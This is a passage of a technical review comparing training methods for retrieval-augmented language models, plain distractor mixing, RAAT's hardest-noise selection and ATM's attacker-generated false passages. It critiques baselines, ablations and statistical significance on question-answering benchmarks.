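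Prompt order can matter as much as a new training method. When Schumacher and colleagues tested their mixed-trained models with both orders, putting the question before the passage raised average accuracy by 3 to 6 points on four models. On irrelevant passages, Llama-3-8B scored 23.0% with the question first and 13.3% with the passage first. The models seem to have trained only on question-first prompts, so part of the gap may come from testing them on a format they hadn't trained on. Either way, results for two methods are not comparable if their prompts differ.

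In RAFT, the form of the target answer had the largest effect. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model to give the answer without written reasoning, accuracy fell from 35.3% to 25.6% on HotpotQA and from 74.0% to 59.1% on a test of writing calls to Hugging Face's model library. Their main baseline is a model fine-tuned on questions and answers without any documents. Without written reasoning, RAFT beat this baseline's best score on only two of the five tests, by 19 points on HotpotQA and by less than 2 on another programming test. It was 3 points worse on PubMed, a set of yes-or-no medical questions. Much of RAFT's reported advantage therefore comes from the reasoning in the targets, not from the distractors.

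Jin and colleagues found a similar benefit from training the model to name the useful passages before answering. In one example, the question is which English chemist discovered the most elements, and the second of forty passages says that Humphry Davy discovered nine. The model trained with plain distractor mixing answered William Ramsay, while the one also trained to reason identified the passage and answered Davy. An adversarial method that includes written reasoning should therefore be compared with a plain mixing baseline that includes it too.

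Studies that report only accuracy may also undervalue plain distractor mixing. In the ablation of *PrismRAG* (2025), distractor training mainly reduced hallucinations, meaning false answers, while separate training on planning the answer both raised accuracy and reduced hallucinations.

### The baseline an adversarial method has to beat

These results suggest that a plain baseline should train on both irrelevant distractors and retrieved ones, preferably from more than one retriever. Some training inputs should place the gold passage among distractors, and others should leave it out. For the share of inputs without it, 20% to 50% is a reasonable range to search. The baseline should match the adversarial method in data, tuning effort, prompt and answer format. It doesn't need a second model or a search for damaging passages.

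Recent recipes cover only part of this. *OpenDecoder* (2026) keeps the first half of the search results and replaces the second half with lower-ranked results and random passages from the collection, sometimes in shuffled order. The distractors are well varied, but the model trains on an ungrounded input only when the top results happen to lack the answer.

The studies also leave out counterfactual passages. The closest are Schumacher and colleagues' false-date passages, but most of these probably still contained the correct answer, since fine-tuned models scored around 80% on them. These experiments therefore don't show how many counterfactual passages a matched baseline should include.

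None of the studies compares plain mixing with an adversarial method, so they don't measure what an adversary would add. They do suggest a limit on its gains for ungrounded inputs, where the best achievable accuracy is roughly the model's accuracy from memory. Shen's group found that fine-tuning without passages usually raised accuracy from memory only a little. On Natural Questions, Yoran's mixture with irrelevant passages scored 0.3 points below accuracy from memory. Shen's models, which were given harder distractors, scored 0.5 to 7 points below it. An adversary that only teaches the model to ignore distractors could gain little more than these differences.

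A model's accuracy with the gold passage alone is the natural ceiling for its accuracy when distractors are added. Shen's group tested the gold passage alone but never with distractors, while the RAFT tests always included distractors. The room for improvement on mixed inputs therefore remains unknown, and this is the kind of input on which Fang and colleagues report the advantage of their adversarial method.

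## Choosing the hardest noise type at each step: the RAAT result

Fang and colleagues developed retrieval-augmented adaptive adversarial training (RAAT) for inputs that mix the gold passage with bad ones. RALM-multiple is the closest of their baselines to a matched one.

### One training step

RAAT fine-tunes Llama-2-7B and builds four inputs for every training question. Fang and colleagues illustrate the passages with the question of how much money the film *Titanic* made:

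- The gold passage gives the worldwide total, $2.187 billion. It forms the first input by itself and also appears in the other three.
- The retrieved distractor is about the box office of *Interstellar*, which made $675 million.
- The irrelevant distractor explains what a ship is.
- The counterfactual passage puts the total for *Titanic* at $5.187 billion.

The target answer is $2.187 billion for all four inputs. The false passage in this example also contradicts itself, since its figures for North America and for other countries add up to only $3.187 billion. A model could learn to spot altered passages from inconsistencies like this.

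At each step the program computes the ordinary loss on all four inputs. It takes the largest, $L_{\max}$, as the main training signal and adds a penalty on the squared gap between the largest and the smallest, $L_{\min}$:

$$L_{\text{ada}} = L_{\max} + w_{\text{reg}}\,(L_{\max}-L_{\min})^2$$

The weight $w_{\text{reg}}$ is 0.1. With the losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9 from the earlier example, the gap is 0.7, the penalty is 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.049, and the adaptive loss is 0.949. The penalty is meant to stop the model from fitting one type of noise at the expense of the others.

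The gradient, which sets the direction of the update, shows how the penalty works. Writing *g* for the gap, it is

$$\nabla L_{\text{ada}} = (1 + 2w_{\text{reg}}\,g)\,\nabla L_{\max} \;-\; 2w_{\text{reg}}\,g\,\nabla L_{\min}$$

With a gap of 0.7, the hardest input gets a weight of 1.14 and the easiest a weight of −0.14. The negative weight alone would make the model slightly worse on the easiest input. But both inputs have the same target answer, so their gradients probably point in similar directions, and the step should stay close to an ordinary update on the hardest input. When the four losses are nearly equal, the penalty has almost no effect.

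The last component is a classifier. Fang and colleagues attach a linear layer to the language model and train it to recognise which of the four kinds of input the model is reading. They expect a model that can tell the kinds of noise apart to answer better. The full loss is

$$L_{\text{RAAT}} = w_{\text{ada}}\,L_{\text{ada}} + w_{\text{cls}}\,L_{\text{cls}}$$

with $w_{\text{ada}}$ = 2 and $w_{\text{cls}}$ = 1. $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the classifier's cross-entropy, which is small when it gives the correct label a high probability. A classifier that guesses evenly among four labels has a cross-entropy of ln 4, about 1.39, against 1.90 for the doubled adaptive loss in the example. Early in training, then, learning to label the noise could have a large influence on the updates.

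### Which inputs the adversary picked

Training made two passes over 4,500 questions and 9,000 updates. Fang and colleagues counted how often each input had the largest loss.

| Input | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gold passage alone | 1,758 | 19.5% |
| Gold and irrelevant distractor | 1,371 | 15.2% |
| Gold and retrieved distractor | 2,706 | 30.1% |
| Gold and counterfactual passage | 3,165 | 35.2% |

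As intended, the selection favours the two harder kinds of noise, but only moderately, choosing them 65% of the time compared with 50% under an equal mixture. In almost a fifth of the updates, the hardest input was the one with no bad passage. For many questions, then, the added passages did little harm, and the difficulty came from the question or the gold passage.

These counts suggest a control that drops the adversary and draws the four inputs at random in the proportions 20, 15, 30 and 35 percent. If that model matched RAAT, the gain would come from the proportions. If RAAT still did better, choosing the noise for each question at each training step would have some value of its own. Fang and colleagues didn't run this comparison; their plain baseline uses all four inputs equally.

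### The test set

The researchers also built the test set, RAG-Bench, with 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The training set has 1,500 from each. The retriever, DPR, is the same type as e5 and returned ten Wikipedia passages per question. Requiring two gold passages among the ten removed almost half of the test questions in Natural Questions and WebQuestions and 38% of those in TriviaQA.

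According to the notes to their published code, Fang and colleagues counted a passage as gold if it had some relation to the question and contained the answer, which they checked by matching text patterns. A passage that mentioned the answer without supporting it could therefore count as gold. The retrieved distractor was the most relevant passage that didn't contain the answer. ChatGPT wrote the false answers for the counterfactual passages. Because the researchers required two gold passages, the altered passage didn't have to be a near copy of the intact one beside it.

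RAG-Bench has four test conditions, one for each kind of input in training. It has no ungrounded inputs, and it is noise-matched, meaning that the same retriever and the same answer swap produced the bad passages for training and testing. A model that learns to recognize traces of ChatGPT's substitutions will do well on it even if it would fail on false passages from another source.

### The scores

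The table gives EM in per cent for Llama-2-7B, untuned and after five kinds of fine-tuning. RetRobust is the mixture recipe of Yoran and colleagues. RALM-multiple (RALM stands for "retrieval-augmented language model") is plain mixing over all four inputs.

| Training | Gold only | + irrelevant | + retrieved distractor | + counterfactual | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.80 | 42.87 | 39.73 | 38.37 | 43.19 |
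| Gold passages only | 74.03 | 72.73 | 66.33 | 65.40 | 69.62 |
| Top two search results | 73.40 | 74.80 | 69.10 | 65.67 | 70.74 |
| RetRobust | 73.80 | 72.97 | 68.30 | 68.43 | 70.88 |
| RALM-multiple | 80.17 | 81.20 | 78.33 | 79.23 | 79.73 |
| RAAT | 83.07 | 82.73 | 81.00 | 82.10 | 82.23 |

RAAT beats every baseline in every condition. On average it beats RetRobust, the best-known baseline, by 11.35 points. RALM-multiple, which has no adversary, beats RetRobust by 8.85 points, so hardest-input selection, the penalty and the classifier together account for the other 2.50 points, or 22% of RAAT's lead over RetRobust. The split is almost the same by F1, where RALM-multiple accounts for 6.86 of the 8.94 points between RetRobust and RAAT.

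RetRobust is also a weak baseline on this test. Its original recipe includes no counterfactual passages and partly trains the model to answer from memory, which RAG-Bench never requires. Fang and colleagues don't say whether they changed the recipe to put a gold passage in every input. RetRobust beat training on gold passages alone by only 1.26 points.

### Accuracy without any noise

RAAT does not lower accuracy on clean inputs, a common risk of adversarial training. Gold-only accuracy rises from 73.80 with RetRobust to 80.17 with RALM-multiple and 83.07 with RAAT.

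Resistance to noise does not easily explain the size of this rise, because gold-only inputs contain no bad passage. On these inputs, RALM-multiple beat the model trained only on gold passages by 6 points, although only a quarter of its own training inputs were gold-only. RAAT's lead over RALM-multiple is 2.90 points on gold-only inputs, slightly more than in any of the noisy conditions.

A more direct measure of noise resistance is the drop from a model's gold-only accuracy to its average over the three noisy conditions.

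| Training | Gold only | Average with noise | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.80 | 40.32 | 11.5 |
| Gold passages only | 74.03 | 68.15 | 5.9 |
| RetRobust | 73.80 | 69.90 | 3.9 |
| RALM-multiple | 80.17 | 79.59 | 0.6 |
| RAAT | 83.07 | 81.94 | 1.1 |

Plain mixing of all noise types had already removed nearly all the harm from these bad passages, so adversarial training could reduce it only a little further. RAAT's scores drop half a point more than RALM-multiple's by EM and half a point less by F1, and differences this small mean little. Adversarial training produced a more accurate model overall than plain mixing did, with about the same sensitivity to noise.

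Practice at rejecting wrong candidates may improve reading even when no bad passage is present, because gold passages contain names and dates other than the answer. Extra training could also explain part of the rise.

### Examples and updates

Fang and colleagues report training RAAT for two passes over the data at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, but they don't give the batch size or the baselines' schedules. The table shows how much training each method would get with two passes and one input per update, except that RAAT uses all four of a question's inputs in a single update.

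| Training | Inputs read | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| RetRobust | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| RALM-multiple | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| RAAT | 36,000 | 9,000 |

Longer training may therefore explain part of RALM-multiple's 8.85-point lead over RetRobust, and the gold-only scores are some evidence that it does. The three baselines with one input per question all score between 73.4 and 74.0 in the gold-only condition, although they trained on very different passages, while RALM-multiple scores 80.2. A baseline trained on repeated copies of the same input would show how much of this gap comes from repetition.

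Extra updates can't explain RAAT's lead over RALM-multiple, since RAAT made no more updates and probably made fewer. Any reduction in updates would have saved little computation. The classifier's loss depends on all four inputs, so the method as written requires computing gradients for each, which is most of RALM-multiple's computation.

RAAT could still have had an advantage in tuning. If the researchers chose the learning rate and number of passes for RAAT and then reused them, those settings may not have suited RALM-multiple, which makes more updates, each based on less data. The validation set has only 300 questions, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2.3 points. Settings chosen on it, including RAAT's three extra weights, could easily look best only because they happened to suit those questions, so both methods may have been run with settings that weren't the best for them.

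### Are 2.5 points more than chance?

With 3,000 questions and accuracies near 80%, the unpaired formula in Miller gives a 95% interval of about ±2 points for the difference between two models. The table applies this formula to RAAT's lead over RALM-multiple.

| Condition | RAAT's lead | 95% interval, unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 2.90 | 0.9 to 4.9 |
| + irrelevant | 1.53 | −0.4 to 3.5 |
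| + retrieved distractor | 2.67 | 0.6 to 4.7 |
| + counterfactual | 2.87 | 0.9 to 4.9 |

All four leads except the one with irrelevant distractors are larger than chance would usually produce. Under the rougher paired threshold of 1.4 points, even the smallest lead would just pass. The interval for the average over all four conditions is at most about ±2 points, so the 2.50-point average lead passes too. The four leads are not independent evidence, because all four conditions use the same 3,000 questions.

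The intervals also don't include variation between training runs. Yoran and colleagues trained a similar model with three random seeds, and its scores on Natural Questions had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If single runs of RAAT and RALM-multiple varied as much, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of about 0.85 points, and a lead of 2.5 would be about three times that. This suggests that RAAT probably did beat RALM-multiple on this test set, plausibly by 1 to 4 points, though the estimate is rough because Yoran and colleagues used a smaller test and a lighter form of fine-tuning. The lead did not reappear when Ding and colleagues reran RAAT on other data and compared it with training on randomly chosen search results.

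### Removing the parts of the loss

Fang and colleagues retrained RAAT without the classifier and then without the penalty.

| Condition | RALM-multiple | RAAT without classifier | RAAT without penalty | Full RAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 80.17 | 82.77 | 83.03 | 83.07 |
| + irrelevant | 81.20 | 82.27 | 79.86 | 82.73 |
| + retrieved distractor | 78.33 | 80.63 | 80.57 | 81.00 |
| + counterfactual | 79.23 | 81.20 | 82.80 | 82.10 |
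| Average | 79.73 | 81.71 | 81.57 | 82.23 |

The classifier adds 0.52 points on average, and the penalty adds 0.66. Both gains are smaller than the likely difference between two training runs, so the averages alone give little reason to keep either part.

Almost all the penalty's benefit is on inputs with an irrelevant distractor, where removing it lowers the score by 2.87 points. Without the penalty, RAAT scores lower on these inputs than plain mixing does. This is probably because training on the largest loss neglects the inputs the model finds easy, and irrelevant distractors were selected least often. On counterfactual inputs, the model does slightly better without the penalty. These results fit the purpose Fang and colleagues give for the penalty, and they also show a weakness of hardest-input selection that equal mixing avoids by design.

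The classifier's largest gain, 0.90 points, is on counterfactual inputs. Fang and colleagues also used t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a plane, to plot the model's internal representations of the four kinds of input. After RAAT, the counterfactual inputs sat far from the other three kinds, which lay close together. The kinds were poorly separated in the models trained on gold passages alone or with RetRobust. The researchers take this as indirect support for RAAT. The plots also fit a narrower explanation, that the model has learned to recognise passages with a swapped answer. This would explain why RAAT loses only 1 point when a counterfactual passage appears alongside the gold one.

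No run removes both the classifier and the penalty, so the experiments don't test hardest-input selection alone. If the two effects add up, a model with selection only would average about 81.05, 1.3 points above plain mixing. The classifier doesn't depend on adversarial training, so a developer could add it to RALM-multiple just as easily. A strictly matched mixing baseline would include it, and might then trail RAAT by about 2 points.

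### The case for the adversary

Besides reporting scores, Fang and colleagues argue that plain mixing depends heavily on what goes into the training data, that the wrong noise can make a model overfit, and that finding the right types and amounts takes a lot of experimenting. RAAT adjusts the amounts automatically, based on which noise the model currently handles worst. This would help a developer who doesn't know in advance which passages will cause trouble.

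The paper's results support half of this argument. The choice of noise types clearly mattered, since the baselines trained without counterfactual passages did much worse on inputs that contained one. The amounts seem to have mattered less. RALM-multiple used fixed, equal shares of each type and came within 2.5 points of RAAT. Developers using RAAT still have to choose the types, because its adversary can only pick from the four inputs they prepare.

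The adversary may have gained so little because it had so few noise types to choose from. In their work on synonym replacement, Ivgi and Berant let the attack examine up to 1,000 reworded versions of each training example at every step. They measured robust accuracy, the share of examples that a model classifies correctly under every rewording an attack could find, and averaged three runs. The table shows how much of the improvement came from adding twelve random rewordings of each example, with no adversary.

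| Task | No augmentation | Twelve random rewordings | Search at every step | Share of gain from random rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence | 80.5 | 84.2 | 85.3 | 77% |
| Film reviews, full length | 41.2 | 60.1 | 78.9 | 50% |
| Yes-or-no questions on a passage | 50.0 | 63.0 | 68.7 | 70% |

The adversary helped most on full-length reviews, which have so many possible rewordings that random samples miss the worst ones. On single sentences, which have about 28 possible rewordings on average, it added only about 1 point. RAAT's choice among four fixed inputs is much closer to the single-sentence case. Plain mixing can train the model on all four, so an adversary isn't needed to find the hardest one.

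Ivgi and Berant's measure also matches RAAT's training objective better than the RAG-Bench average does. RAAT trains on the worst of four inputs, but RAG-Bench averages accuracy over the four conditions. Ivgi and Berant's measure would count a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in all four. RAAT's lead could be larger on that score, particularly if RALM-multiple's errors fall on different questions in different conditions. Fang and colleagues released fixed test inputs for each condition, so anyone who retrains the two models could compute this score.

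## Training against a model that writes false passages: the ATM result

RAAT's adversary can only choose among four inputs that the developer prepared. ATM, the Adversarial Tuning Multi-agent system of Zhu and colleagues, uses a second language model to write new false passages for every question, and trains that model to make them more damaging. This makes the supply of bad passages practically unlimited, so the adversary has more chances to find weaknesses that plain mixing misses.

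*Towards AI Search Paradigm* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint from Baidu, includes multi-agent adversarial training among its methods for making answers robust. Two of its co-authors had worked on ATM. Ding and colleagues describe ATM but didn't rerun it, so the evidence for it comes mainly from the original paper's tables.

### One round of training

The generator, which answers questions, is the 7B chat version of Llama-2. The attacker, which writes false passages, is a 7B chat model from Mistral. Before any attack, Zhu and colleagues fine-tune the generator on questions paired with retrieved passages. They also train it to answer from one passage, to answer with no passage, and to pick out the passage that holds the answer. The paper calls this starting model iteration 0. Its training passages come straight from the retriever, and none are fabricated.

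Each round of adversarial training then has four steps:

1. The attacker receives a question and one highly ranked passage as an example. A prompt tells it to play "a misinformation sharer", and it writes several false passages.
2. The program measures how much each false passage hurts the generator.
3. The most and least harmful passages for each question form a pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model to make the preferred output in a pair more probable, then pushes the attacker towards the more harmful one.
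4. The generator trains on a shuffled list of the retrieved passages and the false ones.

The measure in step 2 is perplexity. For a question *q*, a false passage *d′* and a correct answer *a* of *T* tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(a \mid q, d') = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, q, d')\Big)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the ordinary loss. If the answer is one token long and the generator gives it a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2; at one tenth, it is 10. The attacker therefore gets a high reward for passages that, when given to the generator alone, make it assign a low probability to the true answer.

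The generator's loss in step 4 has two parts. With *C* for the retrieved passages and *C′* for the shuffled list that includes the false ones, it is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, q, C') \;+\; \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P(\cdot \mid a_{<t}, q, C)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid a_{<t}, q, C')\big]$$

The first part is the ordinary loss on the attacked list. The second is a consistency term that penalises the generator for predicting different tokens on the clean and attacked lists. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two probability distributions *p* and *p′* is the sum of $p_i \log(p_i/p'_i)$ over all tokens *i*. The consistency term has weight α, which is 0.2 by default.

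Suppose the answer is one token. The generator gives it a probability of 0.9 on the clean list and 0.5 on the attacked list, and one wrong token gets the remaining probability in each case. The ordinary loss on the attacked list is 0.69. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37, so the weighted consistency term adds 0.07. RAAT's penalty on the gap between its largest and smallest losses has a similar aim, but the ATM term compares whole distributions of predicted tokens.

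Two details of the algorithm affect how to read the results. First, the generator trains on all the false passages, not only the most harmful ones, so the attacker's training affects the generator only by changing what the attacker writes. Second, the passages in step 4 are the ones the attacker wrote in step 1, before its update. The attacker therefore has no training for the task when it writes the round 1 passages, which makes that round counterfactual augmentation with a consistency term. The trained attacker first affects the generator in round 2.

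### What the attacker writes

Zhu and colleagues print passages from each round for the question of who Natalie Portman played in *Star Wars*. The correct answer is Padmé Amidala. In round 1, the less harmful passage of the pair names Padmé Amidala, then adds a rumour that Portman also appeared as a young Princess Leia. This "fabrication" contains the correct answer, so it counts as a gold passage under the usual definition. In round 3, the more harmful passage calls the character Padmé Naboo and warns readers not to confuse her with a senator named Padmé Amidicla.

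The attacker gets a higher reward for passages that leave out the correct answer, because such passages raise perplexity. Part of its improvement may therefore come from learning to leave the answer out. According to the paper's appendix, the attacker's prompt includes the correct answer to help the attacker keep it out of the passages, but the printed prompt has places only for the question and the example passage.

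Zhu and colleagues also find that the generator's loss on the attacker's passages rises over the rounds, so the attacker does get better at hurting the generator, at least when the input has a single passage. Their test inputs instead contain five retrieved passages alongside the false ones.

### Gains over rivals and gains over the starting model

The test questions come from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. Each input contains the five top-ranked Wikipedia passages and five passages that another model, Mixtral-8×7B, wrote for the test. The table compares the generator after round 2, which Zhu and colleagues use as their main example, with the best outside baseline and its starting model.

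| Dataset and metric | Best outside baseline | ATM start | ATM round 2 | Lead over baseline | Gain over start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, subspan EM | 50.46 (RetRobust) | 49.73 | 57.73 | 7.27 | 8.00 |
| TriviaQA, subspan EM | 66.86 (Self-RAG) | 66.63 | 69.33 | 2.47 | 2.70 |
| WebQuestions, subspan EM | 49.47 (RetRobust) | 46.75 | 48.91 | −0.56 | 2.16 |
| Natural Questions, F1 | 56.72 (RetRobust) | 55.73 | 63.23 | 6.51 | 7.50 |
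| TriviaQA, F1 | 68.02 (RAAT) | 70.01 | 72.30 | 4.28 | 2.29 |
| WebQuestions, F1 | 52.03 (RAAT) | 54.26 | 56.31 | 4.28 | 2.05 |

Self-RAG is a 13B model trained to decide when to retrieve and to judge what it retrieves. The RetRobust model here is also 13B, while RAAT and ATM are 7B.

On Natural Questions, with half the input passages false, ATM's starting model had been through only ordinary fine-tuning on retrieved passages. It still scored about the same by subspan EM as two methods designed for robustness, RetRobust and the adversarial method RAAT (49.78). On TriviaQA and WebQuestions, its F1 was about 2 points above the best outside baseline, so roughly half of ATM's final lead on those datasets existed before adversarial training began.

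The outside baselines had much less suitable training than ATM. ATM's training questions come from the training splits of all three datasets, where Fang and colleagues count about 162,000 questions. RAAT trained on 4,500 of them, with inputs of at most 512 tokens, too short for ten 100-word passages. Yoran and colleagues trained RetRobust on 1,000 examples, all from Natural Questions, with one passage for each search. The 13B size of the RetRobust baseline suggests that Zhu and colleagues tested the published model instead of applying its training recipe to their own generator. Any lead ATM has over these models therefore combines the effects of data, input length, model size and the adversary.

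The gain over the starting model is a better measure because the base model and answer format are the same. It averages 4.3 points by subspan EM and 3.9 by F1. If the tests used the full test splits (3,610 questions for Natural Questions, 11,313 for TriviaQA and 2,032 for WebQuestions), a lead would have to be roughly 1.6, 0.9 and 2.2 points, respectively, to be significant in a paired test. By that standard, the gains on Natural Questions and TriviaQA are clearly significant, and the 2.16-point gain on WebQuestions is borderline.

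### What the consistency term contributes

Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with four values of α. Setting α to 0 removes the consistency term and leaves the ordinary loss on attacked lists. The table gives subspan EM averaged over the three datasets. The starting model scored 54.4 on this measure.

| α | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0 | 55.3 | 55.1 |
| 0.1 | 56.1 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
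| 0.2 | 55.8 | 58.7 | 57.5 |
| 0.5 | 53.4 | 53.2 | 51.6 |

Most of ATM's average gain depends on the consistency term. With the ordinary loss alone, three rounds of training on fabricated passages improved the average by less than 1 point. Round 2, the first to use the trained attacker, added only 0.3 points.

Training with the ordinary loss (α = 0) produced most of ATM's gain on TriviaQA but less than half of it on Natural Questions and WebQuestions. On TriviaQA, its best score was 68.83, in round 2, a gain of 2.2 points compared with ATM's 2.7. On Natural Questions, its best was 52.89, in round 3, a gain of 3.2 points compared with 8.0. On WebQuestions, its best was 47.31, a gain of 0.6 points compared with 2.2.

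A consistency term can be used without an adversary because it needs only a clean list of passages and a corrupted version of the same list. The corrupted version could contain retrieved distractors or false passages from any model, so a developer who uses plain mixing could add the term by running a second pass through the model for each example. The term may work better with a strong attacker, since harmful passages change the predictions more and leave more to correct. The experiments vary only α, so they can't separate this interaction from the term's own effect.

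At α = 0.5, the generator fell below its starting point, with its score on Natural Questions dropping from 49.73 to 48.81, 47.13 and then 44.37 over the three rounds. A possible reason is that a model can satisfy the consistency term in unhelpful ways. Making its clean prediction less confident or relying less on the passages would bring the two predictions closer together.

### Choosing α and the number of rounds

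The method is sensitive to its settings, so how Zhu and colleagues chose them matters. They describe α as "pre-set", and their account of the data mentions training and test questions but no validation set. The default α of 0.2 with two rounds gives the best of the twelve test results in the table above, which cover each combination of α and round.

If they chose these settings by test score, the reported gain is somewhat too high, because the best result was probably a little lucky. The two closest results, α = 0.1 and α = 0.2, both after round 3, average 57.6 and 57.5. All six results with α at 0.1 or 0.2 average 57.1, which is 2.7 points above the starting model, compared with 4.3 for the best one. That average includes round 1, when training had barely begun, so it probably understates what a developer with a proper validation set would get. A gain of around 3 points is a reasonable estimate.

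The results also vary from round to round by more than sampling error on the test set would explain. With α = 0, the TriviaQA score fell 3.6 points between rounds 2 and 3, from 68.83 to 65.22, while the standard error of one score is about 0.4. Such swings come from training itself, and Zhu and colleagues report one run for each setting. They write that performance converges after at most three rounds, but with the default α, subspan EM scores fell on all three datasets between rounds 2 and 3, by 1.7, 1.4 and 0.4 points. A developer would therefore need a validation set to know when to stop.

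### The missing control

The model after round 2 has had two more rounds of training than the starting model, with the attacker, the false passages, the shuffling and the consistency term all introduced at once, so comparing the two models can't separate the effects of these changes. A control for the extra training would train the same starting model for two rounds on ordinary retrieved lists. A control for the adversary would also add false passages, but from an attacker kept in its initial state. With the same number of passages, the same shuffling and the same α, this control would be a matched mixing baseline, and its difference from ATM would measure the effect of training the attacker.

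The closest evidence is an ablation on Natural Questions, limited to round 1 and scored by F1.

| Training in round 1 | F1 |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.73 |
| Shuffled retrieved passages, no fabrications | 54.39 |
| Retrieved and fabricated passages, not shuffled | 56.68 |
| Retrieved and fabricated passages, shuffled | 58.90 |

An extra training round without fabrications lowered F1 by 1.3 points, which is evidence against longer training as the explanation for the gain. But this was a single round on one dataset, and the model trained without fabrications was at a disadvantage because they make up half of the test inputs.

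Fabricated passages raised F1 by 4.5 points when the lists were shuffled. But in round 1 the untrained attacker writes these passages, so the gain measures the value of including false passages in training, not of training the attacker. Any developer could produce such passages by prompting a language model once per question and storing the results.

Shuffling the passages raised F1 by 2.2 points. Without shuffling, training on the fabrications added less than 1 point over the starting model. The published algorithm joins the block of fabrications to the block of retrieved passages, so a model trained on unshuffled lists could learn to ignore the fabrications based on their position. Random order removes this shortcut with almost no extra computation.

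From round 1 to round 2, subspan EM with the default α rose by 4.7 points on Natural Questions, 2.6 on TriviaQA and 1.3 on WebQuestions. These are the first gains to which a trained attacker could have contributed, but they could also come from a second round of training with the consistency term. Without the control, we can't separate the two effects.

The argument for training the attacker is that a fixed source of noise stops being a challenge once the generator has adapted to it. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Context-attended Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multi-step Retrieval Augmented Generation* that fine-tuning on predetermined noise lacks adaptability in long inputs. Their method alternates between making adversarial passages harder and training the answering model on them by reinforcement learning. A frozen-attacker control would test this argument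 directly and take less compute than ATM, which trains all the parameters of two 7B models. Zhu and colleagues used sixteen A100 GPUs for ATM and list the long training time as a limitation.

### Rankings that change with the metric

Zhu and colleagues report three metrics, and on two of the datasets the winner depends on which one a reader picks.

| Model | WebQuestions subspan EM | WebQuestions EM | TriviaQA subspan EM | TriviaQA EM |
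|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetRobust (13B) | 49.47 | 38.05 | 66.72 | 58.39 |
| RAAT (7B) | 46.75 | 45.08 | 63.99 | 60.64 |
| ATM start (7B) | 46.75 | 44.93 | 66.63 | 57.81 |
| ATM round 2 (7B) | 48.91 | 47.28 | 69.33 | 59.77 |

On WebQuestions, RetRobust scores 0.6 points higher than ATM in subspan EM, which counts answers that contain the reference, but 9.2 points lower in EM, which requires an exact match. RetRobust's answers contained the reference along with other words in 11% of questions, compared with only 3% on Natural Questions, the dataset it trained on. It probably added words because it never learned the answer style of WebQuestions, while ATM trained on that dataset with a prompt that asks for a very short phrase. ATM's lead in EM therefore reflects answer length much more than resistance to false passages.

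On TriviaQA, the metrics differ in the opposite direction. RAAT beats ATM by 0.9 points in EM, but ATM leads by 5.3 points in subspan EM and 4.3 in F1. ATM more often adds words to a correct answer here, so EM understates its advantage.

The choice of metric matters much less when both models share an answer format. On Natural Questions, ATM gains 8.0 points over its starting model by subspan EM, 8.0 by EM and 7.5 by F1. The gains on each of the other two datasets are also similar across the three metrics, which is another reason to prefer this comparison.

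### Other fabricating models

The attacker and Mixtral-8×7B, which wrote the test passages, both come from Mistral, so the false passages in training and testing may resemble each other. Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with passages from two other models, the larger Mixtral-8×22B and Meta's Llama-3-70B. The table gives subspan EM.

| Model that wrote the false passages | Tested model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
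|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8×7B | RetRobust | 50.5 | 66.7 | 49.5 |
| | ATM start | 49.7 | 66.6 | 46.8 |
| | ATM round 2 | 57.7 | 69.3 | 48.9 |
| Mixtral-8×22B | RetRobust | 58.6 | 68.0 | 46.3 |
| | ATM start | 51.5 | 67.5 | 45.3 |
| | ATM round 2 | 55.9 | 70.4 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | RetRobust | 52.3 | 58.4 | 45.3 |
| | ATM start | 43.3 | 55.1 | 44.5 |
| | ATM round 2 | 48.2 | 61.2 | 46.2 |

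On Natural Questions, RetRobust leads ATM by 2.6 and 4.1 points with the two new fabricators. Round 3 of ATM's training narrowed these leads to 1.1 and 3.1 points. ATM leads only by EM after round 3 with passages from Mixtral-8×22B, by 0.8 points. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge RetRobust's advantage with Llama-3-70B and call their own result comparable. RetRobust was trained by plain distractor mixing, without counterfactual passages, so a model trained this way can beat ATM when half the passages are false. But RetRobust has nearly twice as many parameters as ATM, and a fair test would need a 7B version trained on the same questions.

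ATM leads on TriviaQA with every fabricator. On WebQuestions, its lead with the new fabricators is under 1 point, a gap that could easily be due to chance. These tests don't include RAAT.

ATM also outperforms its starting model when a different model writes the false passages. The average gain after round 2 was 4.3 points with passages from Mixtral-8×7B, 2.9 with Mixtral-8×22B and 4.2 with Llama-3-70B. But on Natural Questions, the gain fell from 8.0 points with Mixtral-8×7B to between 4 and 5 with either new fabricator, so some of the original gain on that dataset probably depended on how Mixtral-8×7B writes.

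RetRobust's score on Natural Questions rose by 8 points when the larger Mixtral model replaced the smaller one as the source of false passages. The retrieved passages should have been the same, so the false ones must have differed in difficulty. Perhaps some of them contained the correct answer, as the attacker's did in the *Star Wars* example, and the share varied between the two Mixtral models.

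### New questions and inputs without fabrications

PopQA is a set of factual questions that played no part in ATM's training. The results there are uneven.

| Model | Subspan EM | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetRobust (13B) | 48.34 | 37.69 | 50.76 |
| ATM start | 42.50 | 34.09 | 44.69 |
| ATM round 1 | 51.42 | 42.06 | 54.05 |
| ATM round 2 | 46.11 | 37.62 | 48.57 |
| ATM round 3 | 48.92 | 40.15 | 52.13 |

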